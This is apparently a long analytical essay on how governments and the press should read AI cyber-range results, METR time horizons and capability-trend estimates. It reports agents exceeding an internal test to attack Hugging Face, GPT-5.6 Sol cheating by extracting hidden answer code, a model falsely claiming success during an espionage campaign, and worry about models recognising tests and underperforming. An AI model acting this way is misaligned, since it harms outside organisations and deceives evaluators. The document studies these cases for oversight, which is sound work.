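On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced the model, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that Anthropic "may have found a way" to break open "the whole cyber risk world". The only qualification in that sentence is "may". Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reported the remark and his call for regulators to understand the model's implications quickly.

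In May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, told firms in a joint statement that the cyber capabilities of current models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed and lower cost. They cited no test. UK AISI's range results don't establish that models outperform skilled practitioners, because its posts estimate how long people would take to finish the attack but give no human success rate to compare with the model's 3 or 6 in 10. The claim about speed has better support, for instance from the 12-hour puzzle that GPT-5.5 solved in minutes.

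By July, Bailey was much more precise. In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) wrote that success in simulated environments "does not, alone, show" that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets. He cited UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 and repeated its main caveat. He added three obstacles that the range could not measure: the best models still struggled to work persistently and covertly in harder conditions, they could be expensive to use at scale, and only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions. He warned that all three might be temporary.

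His letter has weak points too. He wrote that malicious actors could "in theory" use frontier AI to help them attack institutions, but Anthropic had reported eight months earlier that attackers were already using one of its models. Cost may also be less of an obstacle than he suggested, at least for a single target. In a separate project, UK AISI found that a model could, for less than £150, work out a five-step route through a real misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

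The Bank's committees left the question open. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee agreed that the effect on financial stability would depend on how fast models improved, how far their abilities spread to malicious actors, and how quickly firms adapted their defences. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) then set out three scenarios. In one, practical limits still prevent reliable autonomous attacks at scale on well-defended targets. In the worst, offensive abilities improve quickly, attackers get access to them and firms fall behind.

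This is a good way to use a test result that doesn't fully answer the question. The Bank could recommend fixing software flaws faster in every scenario, because models that find more flaws will create more repair work even if no criminal uses the models. It also noticed that rushed repairs can cause outages.

### The argument that such tests don't measure risk

Some researchers think inferring danger from these tests is misguided. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, start from the standard parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how bad the consequences will be. A capability score identifies a hazard. It also gives some evidence of frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but no evidence of how bad the consequences will be.

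Attackers are also more likely to adopt a tool if it saves them money, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little skill and gets past existing defences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate this with phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A separate industry count fell suddenly that year, which the group behind it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If so, attackers were limited by access to domains, and better emails would not have helped them much.

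Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at Cisco, also wrote 100 requests for the kind of small technical help an attacker might want and put them to three leading models of the time. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 gave correct answers a little over half the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a third of the time. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate, lower than those figures alone might suggest, because such help speeds up known techniques without letting a complete beginner carry out an attack. They ask evaluators either to assess risk properly or to state that their findings concern only technical ability.

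They take seriously the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is worth doing as an early warning. They reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to choose. That is true, but it is an argument about research priorities and gives an official no reason to ignore a warning from a test that has already been run.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts a cruder version of the sceptical argument from 2026. Some people pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. A few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence, for the same reason that five years without a biological attack would be.

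### What the two incidents add

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. By Anthropic's account, people made a few important decisions and the model did most of the work, though the model sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had not.

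In July 2026, two days after Bailey's letter to the Treasury Committee, OpenAI agents taking an internal security test began attacking Hugging Face. The research organisation METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible.

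Unlike exercises on a range, these incidents involved real organisations that had not prepared for a test and had whatever defences they normally used, and the intrusions had real effects. The espionage campaign is also evidence of adoption, because a capable group chose to use a model for much of an attack. It happened months before Mythos Preview existed, so attackers did not need the most capable model of 2026 to find AI useful.

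The campaign fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework well. They had said that wide automation of an attack would be more worrying than the question-and-answer help they tested, and that skilled attackers would increase the harm. Their "moderate" rating covered help from the chatbots they tested, so it doesn't apply to agents that can carry out an attack. The Hugging Face intrusion fits less well. Their factors explain why an attacker would adopt a tool, but no attacker adopted one here. The agents went beyond their task, so the savings and ease of use that matter to a criminal did not limit the danger.

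Neither incident shows whether models can reliably defeat good defences. A break-in shows that the defences failed on that occasion, and an outsider usually can't tell how strong they were. Connor Axiotes overlooked this in a Daily Mail column after the Hugging Face attack. According to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*, he claimed that a rogue model could easily infiltrate every high street bank. He generalised from one technology company to all banks without any evidence about the banks. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, called Axiotes's criticism of the Bank of England's own defences "totally wrong", but declined to describe those defences for security reasons, so readers could not check either man's claim. The evidence easily supports Bailey's broader statement that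 frontier AI "may make cyber-attacks faster and easier to perpetrate".

### Why neither source gives the frequency of attacks

UK AISI can calculate a success rate from the ten attempts it chose to make, but those attempts don't show how many criminals will try, how often or against whom. The same range result is therefore compatible with very different numbers of real intrusions. If attackers succeed in 30% of their attempts on companies like the simulated one, 100 attempts a year will lead to 30 intrusions, and 10,000 will lead to 3,000.

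Incidents have the opposite problem. Each one is a real success, but analysts usually don't know how many other attempts failed, or how many succeeded without being noticed or reported. Anthropic can look for misuse only in its own systems. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that if attackers moved to open-weight models, developers would see less of what they did.

Even a complete record of major AI-run intrusions would, for now, give only a rough estimate of how often they happen. If the record contained exactly one intrusion in a year, the 95% interval for the average rate would run from about one in 40 years to between five and six a year. An official who concluded from that one incident that "these attacks now happen every year" would be picking a single rate from that range.

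### Three claims about the range result

In a simulated network with no defenders, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. To support this claim, an evaluator needs only a record of the runs, including the model's version, its computing budget and the access it started with. UK AISI published these conditions with the result. An official can safely repeat the claim as long as they keep the words "simulated" and "no defenders".

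The claim "Current models can take over the networks of small, poorly protected companies once they get inside" is about real companies, so supporting it requires success on several different networks and some reason to think those networks resemble real ones. The newer version's success on both ranges helps, as does the route a model found through a real misconfiguration. Tests on a sample of ordinary company networks, with their owners' permission, would be better evidence. The existing evidence is good enough for a minister to make this claim, provided the minister doesn't imply that models would usually succeed.

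The claim that "AI will make successful attacks on well-defended companies more common" needs much more evidence. Evaluators would first have to run the same attack with and without active defenders. If defenders cut the true completion rate from 30% to 6%, evaluators would need about 40 attempts on each version of the network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra rests partly on attacks against hardened software, which are more relevant than attacks on an undefended range but still don't involve a security team that responds. Someone would then have to show that attackers can get such models and choose to use them. They would also have to count successful attacks over several years and separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as the closure of a free domain service.

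## When a score is only a lower bound

A model that completes the last step of a cyber range might have been able to go much further, but the range has no more steps to test it on. METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident, reached a similar limit in May 2026 when measuring how long a task AI models can complete. It could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", which is a lower bound because the true figure could be higher. The following month, METR got three very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not trust any of them.

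### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains the method it used for both models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first times people on the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It hires professionals in those fields, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. One task in the original set was to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without duplicating any. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling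 graph* that experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average to complete it.

The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against task length. A simple version of the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With *h* at two hours and *k* at 1, a model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would therefore be only half an hour.

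A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company's work resembles the tasks GPT-5 always fails, trying again won't help.

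The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 16 hours.

### Mythos Preview at the top of the scale

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can do and plenty that it can't. It had too few tasks that Mythos Preview couldn't do, because only 5 of the 228 were at least 16 hours long.

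With so few long tasks, one result can change the estimate a lot. Suppose all five tasks took exactly 16 hours and the horizon depended only on them. Under the simple curve above, success on two of the five would give a horizon of about 11 hours, and success on three would give 24. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, which makes the estimate steadier, but the shorter ones are of little use for finding where a strong model begins to fail.

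The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. When METR (2026) announced the task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours, so the data are compatible with a true horizon of ten hours. The phrase "at least 16 hours" reflects METR's view that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. An official could easily mistake 16 hours for a guaranteed minimum, although 8.5 hours is closer to one.

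The success rate matters as much as the interval. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces the 80%-success version of METR's chart, where Mythos Preview is at about four hours. A government that needs dependable work from a model should ask for this figure, but the 50% figure may be more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's horizon depends on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated.

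| Model and scoring rule | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose that in ten runs of a task, a model succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly in the runs where it cheated. Discarding those runs assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone like the rest. For Sol, discarding runs also left METR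 with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

If an official wants one number, the person briefing them should say that METR doesn't have a reliable one. If the official needs an entry for a table, 11.3 hours is the most defensible, because METR normally counts cheating as failure. The entry should also give the range of 5 to 40 hours and the scoring rule. METR's overall judgement is more useful for most decisions. METR thought that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

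The official should also hear about the cheating. Extracting hidden code from a test environment is an ability, even if METR didn't set out to measure it, and it matters to anyone who plans to run the model on a computer with private files.

The press mostly handled Sol's result well. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) named the main problem in its headline and explained that a horizon isn't a running time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating and reported that METR considered none of the figures reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained all three scoring rules, but also ranked Sol's 11.3 hours level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. The intervals overlap too much to support that ranking. Lee (2026), in *Why it's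 getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR could compare the models more precisely task by task, since they all take the same test, but the three horizons alone aren't enough to do that.

### Why a model may be able to do more than its score shows

Even a test with enough hard tasks can understate a model's ability. Evaluators have to stop each run at some point, and a model that runs out of computing budget fails a task it might have finished. METR checks for this after its runs. It also tries different agent software on a small separate set of tasks, because poor tools cause failures that have little to do with the model. A refusal also counts as a failure, even if the model knows the answer. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol in addition to the final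 one, apparently to avoid this problem.

Better tools can raise a score substantially. The Naptime project's tools raised the share of software flaws of one type that GPT-4 Turbo exploited from 5% to 71%. Both scores were valid lower bounds, but a reader who saw only the first could not have told how much higher the second would be. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 50%, the same model would have been far below it with the old tools and well above it with the new ones. More attempts can partly make up for poor tools. If the old setup had a 5% chance of success on every flaw, an attacker would need about 24 independent attempts per flaw to match the 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴).

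Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out its full ability. They accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse by a particular group if the evaluators were better at elicitation than that group. Developers can gain this advantage by testing versions without safety training or by training a model specifically for the task. But attackers can do the same with an open-weight model, and they can also use tools developed after the evaluation.

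A model may also do worse on purpose if it recognises a test. After examining GPT-5's written reasoning, METR judged in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that the model was unlikely to be doing this. That judgement may become harder to make. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model will deliberately fail it, but a model can't do so without recognising the test.

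### Why a score may overstate what a model can do

Barnett and Thiergart write that when a model completes a task, evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much. But a model can complete a task without having the ability the task is supposed to measure. For example, a model that finds the expected answer to a coding task in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can write the code. The same is true if it saw the answer in training, which is why METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished. Flawed tasks can make a score too high or too low, since a faulty marking program may accept bad work or reject good work.

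Even with honest runs and sound tasks, a model's measured success rate can be higher than its true rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on UK AISI's range. This showed that it could complete the attack, but the confidence interval for its success rate began at 7%, so the measured 30% was not a lower bound.

Real work is also messier than a test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: software can score them all automatically, they involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have penalties for mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Witkin is right that success on clean tasks isn't enough to show that AI will replace workers or cause disasters. But he goes too far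 in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no information about either, because a model that can't do clean tasks is unlikely to manage messy ones.

Developers' records suggest that the difference is large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. On this evidence, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real research was no more than a few hours.

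Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's work and nine minutes for Google's. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. Task times in the two kinds of data also aren't directly comparable, because METR's professionals were new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons would be three to four times as long as Naam's.

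METR itself has begun to test messier work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

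Test scores may overstate some dangers more than others. Some parts of a cyberattack resemble METR's tasks more closely than most office work does, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback, so a high score on written biology questions is a weaker guide to what someone could achieve with the model's help.

### Wordings for a non-technical reader

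Short versions of the Mythos Preview result invite different mistakes.

| Wording | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|
| "It can work on its own for 16 hours." | Treating the time a person needs as the model's running time |
| "It can do tasks that take people 16 hours." | Expecting it to succeed nearly every time, at any kind of work |
| "Its time horizon is at least 16 hours." | Treating 16 hours as a guaranteed minimum |
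| "It completed some 16-hour tasks." | Assuming success was either rare or routine, since "some" fits both |
| "It is too capable for METR to measure." | Thinking that it passed every task |

The fourth is close to the wording of a Faster, Please! newsletter article, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The article added METR's warning about noise, but described METR's tests as "difficult real-world tasks".

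Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gave policymakers a better example. They wrote that the best systems could complete software engineering and related research tasks of over two hours "with 50% reliability", and explained that the length refers to how long the tasks take humans. They gave no interval, but METR did in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it put the horizon "between 75m and 350m" and gave the point estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes only in brackets. Hurried readers will probably remember whichever comes first, so it helps to start with the range.

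For Mythos Preview, a minister could say: "In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of the model would succeed about half the time at self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person between 8.5 and 55 hours. The test had too few long tasks to give a more exact estimate." Some listeners will assume that the model could do a week of their own staff's work, so the minister should add that real projects are usually harder for models than test tasks of the same length. The date matters because METR's November update added much longer tasks, and testing the same model on them could change the estimate.

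## Reporting a trend instead of one model's score

Even a carefully worded result for Mythos Preview describes a model that its developer will soon replace. Major legislation takes years, so a law based on one model's score will mostly apply to that model's successors. A rate of improvement stays useful for longer because it can help officials judge how soon a rule will need revising or how long companies have to prepare.

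UK AISI published its first collection of such rates, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drawing on two years of work on more than 30 models. Until then, it had mainly shared its results with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists informing policy decisions among the report's uses. UK AISI left the names of models and companies off its charts. This makes it harder to use a chart to judge one company, but readers also can't check which models produced a trend.

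### "Doubling every eight months"

Most of the charts show success rates. For example, on software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. It can't rise eightfold again because it can't exceed 100%, whereas task length has no upper limit. UK AISI used METR's method to estimate models' 50% time horizon on cyber tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that they complete half the time. It rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

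In the body of the report, UK AISI calls eight months "an estimated upper bound", meaning that the true doubling time could be shorter. It left this out of the executive summary. It also wrote there that "performance in some areas" was doubling, though it had measured the length of tasks that models can complete. A model that can do two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks isn't necessarily twice as useful to an attacker.

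The government was more exact in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, writing that the duration of "some cyber tasks" was doubling. It was less careful about biology. UK AISI had written that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but gave no results for novices without one. The government wrote that models were helping non-experts do lab work "that would previously have been out of reach", which implies that they could not have done it without a model. Two months later, the trial by Hong and colleagues found no such difference in how many beginners finished with and without a model.

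### From 8 months to 4.7

UK AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its May 2026 post on cyber progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute wrote that it was "unclear whether this represents a new, faster trend".

If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) over a two-year legislative process. That factor is 8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 34 for a doubling time of 4.7 months.

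UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. An 8-fold increase would bring that to about two hours by September 2027, and a 34-fold increase to about nine hours. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview had already succeeded on every attempt at all six of the institute's tasks that take an expert over eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed of progress. Even so, a plan based on the eight-month doubling time would have been badly wrong within a year.

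Progress may have sped up by less than the two figures suggest. The chart in the Trends Report begins in early 2023, while the February estimate begins in late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. The Trends Report also used experts' estimates for task lengths, whereas for the May post UK AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks.

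The February estimate also rests on only a few models. UK AISI calculated that leaving out any one of them would put the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range matters little for the claim that task length doubles in months rather than years. Over two years, though, task length would grow 58-fold at the faster rate and 28-fold at the slower one.

The test may not be able to track the trend for much longer. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon for them.

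### How the start date changes the message

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times from three different starting points, for 50% success on tasks that are mostly software and research.

| Estimate | Data from | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | early 2023 | 8 months | 8 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | late 2024 | 4.7 months | about 34 times |
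| METR, full series | 2019 | 196 days | about 13 times |
| METR, recent models | 2023 | 131 days | about 48 times |
| METR, newest models | 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times |

Two advisers could therefore use METR's data to tell a minister to expect growth of 13 times or 300 times, and both would be quoting it accurately. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, or about a month of work, would take five more doublings. That would happen in early 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, or in the summer of 2028 if each took 196 days. A law that took effect at the start of 2028 would come after models reached that horizon on the first projection, but before they reached it on the second.

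A long series includes more models, but it may average the present pace with an earlier, slower one. A short series reflects a recent change better but has less data. Someone who picks its start date after seeing the chart can also pick a steep stretch. METR first suggested in 2025 that progress might have sped up the year before. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that suggestion was based on six data points. Another LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, argues that METR's results show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Its example is that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

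UK AISI started its series in late 2024 because a new kind of model had arrived. An official who is given a rate based on a short series should ask why the series starts when it does and ask to see the longer series.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR's doubling time was 165 days on its old set of tasks and 131 days on the new one. Over two years, that difference raises growth from about 21-fold to 48-fold. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper.

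In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The table above uses the uncorrected January figures. The correction probably changes the doubling time only slightly. If task length doubles every 89 days for two years and only the last value falls by 20%, the doubling time rises to about 93 days.

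Larger errors in a single model's horizon also affect a projection less than the choice of doubling time does. METR found that leaving out its publicly available tasks would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7. With a doubling time of 89 days, an error of that size moves a projected date by about two months. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 moved the projected date for a month of work by nearly a year and a half.

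### How far open-weight models trail

Evaluators can also report a trend as a lag. Because nobody can take back published weights, officials want to know how soon open-weight models will match today's closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Open models released through most of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

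On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. On the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best closed models when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, which is outside the range in the headline. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

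It also warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results. Other estimates of the lag, none of which measures it in biology, vary with the tests used. CAISI had put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models across several subjects. In the Trends Report, UK AISI used outside data to estimate a general gap of four months on mainstream benchmarks and up to eight on METR's tasks. It suggested that trailing developers may concentrate more on the mainstream benchmarks.

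UK AISI wrote that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched all came out before those jumps. An official who adds 4 to 7 months to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and expects an open-weight equivalent between August and November is therefore assuming that the same lag will apply to those jumps. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in July, three months after Mythos Preview first did, but in only one of ten attempts.

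A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability either. If the closed models' task length doubles every 8 months, a six-month lag means they can do tasks about 1.7 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lag means they can do tasks about 1.8 times as long.

Price also affects what attackers can do with an open model. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

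### Whether to extrapolate for officials

The best argument for giving officials a projection is that a rate can be fairly reliable even when the individual scores are not. One of the original METR paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says estimating the slope of the long-run trend was more important than estimating any model's exact horizon. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to that slope. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 were. A reader replied that the conclusion of exponential growth was still hard to attack.

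Results from different tasks also roughly agree. When UK AISI fitted a trend to METR's data from late 2024 onward, excluding Mythos Preview, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months. The two organisations use similar methods and test many of the same models, so this is weaker support than two unrelated studies would provide. Still, a law that treats current abilities as fixed relies on its own forecast of no growth, which the data support less than any of the rates in the table.

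The main argument against projections is that past growth doesn't show when growth will slow. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. But the early part of an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, also looks exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing. As of May 2026, the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed no sign of a slowdown.

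The recent acceleration may also be partly a measurement error. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that if METR's estimates of how long people take on the longer tasks are consistently wrong, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Projections are also easy to apply to the wrong kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. METR's main tasks are all self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others, so a projected horizon of several months is hard to interpret. UK AISI wrote that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

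These objections are much stronger against a projection of several years than against one of several months. At 4.7 months per doubling, task length grows about sixfold in a year, and at 8 months it nearly triples. Growth at either rate is a good reason to review a capability threshold at least once a year, but both rates are too unreliable for legislators to set a date in law by which models will have some dangerous ability.

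### The ministers' four months

In their April letter, Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that UK AISI had assessed that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months before. They asked businesses to plan for capabilities increasing rapidly over the next year.

This wording leaves out all of UK AISI's limits. The institute had measured the length of cyber tasks that models could complete at a stated success rate and with a cap on computing. A business leader could easily take "capabilities" to mean that attacks would double in number or severity every four months. The words "compared to every 8 months previously" also suggest one measurement repeated at two dates, although the two published estimates covered different periods.

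The 4-month figure is hard to trace. UK AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and rounding it down to 4 raises the implied growth over two years from 34-fold to 64-fold. The ministers may have had a newer internal estimate that included Mythos Preview. But UK AISI still gave 4.7 months in its post the following month and declined to call the latest results a trend.

Computer Weekly then repeated the figure and attributed it to UK AISI. The trade body techUK wrote in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* that "AISI's latest report found" it, although the figure in the Trends Report was eight months. Press coverage of UK AISI's own post in May was better. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quoted the institute's statement that the evidence doesn't show how the rate will change or how models would perform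 against defended systems.

Other ministerial statements were vaguer. A week after the letter, Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience and said the threat was "changing faster than any previous government has had to confront". In a written answer in May, Lloyd (2026), a government whip in the House of Lords, described AI capabilities as "accelerating quickly". Such phrases are less likely to be wrong than a doubling time, but they don't help anyone set a timetable.

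The ministers' security advice holds at any of these rates. The error would matter more if the government used the four-month figure to set the date of a new legal duty or to decide how much to spend each year on defence.

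## How the International AI Safety Report condensed the biological and cyber evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* gives ministers an overview of the evidence, instead of one institute's doubling time. Governments commissioned the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It has seven pages on cyberattacks and seven on biological and chemical weapons. The executive summary condenses the cyberattack pages to four sentences and the weapons pages to three.

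### Who writes it and how it is layered

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report series, and UK AISI and the research institute Mila provide its secretariat. A writing team of over 30 people decides the content. Government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies comment on a draft. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose tests supply much of the evidence on biology.

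Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write on Bengio's website that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The countries include China, India and the UK, but not the United States. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy, and a disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent any government's views. Fattahi (2026) nevertheless described the edition as "backed by over 30 countries" in a think-tank summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*.

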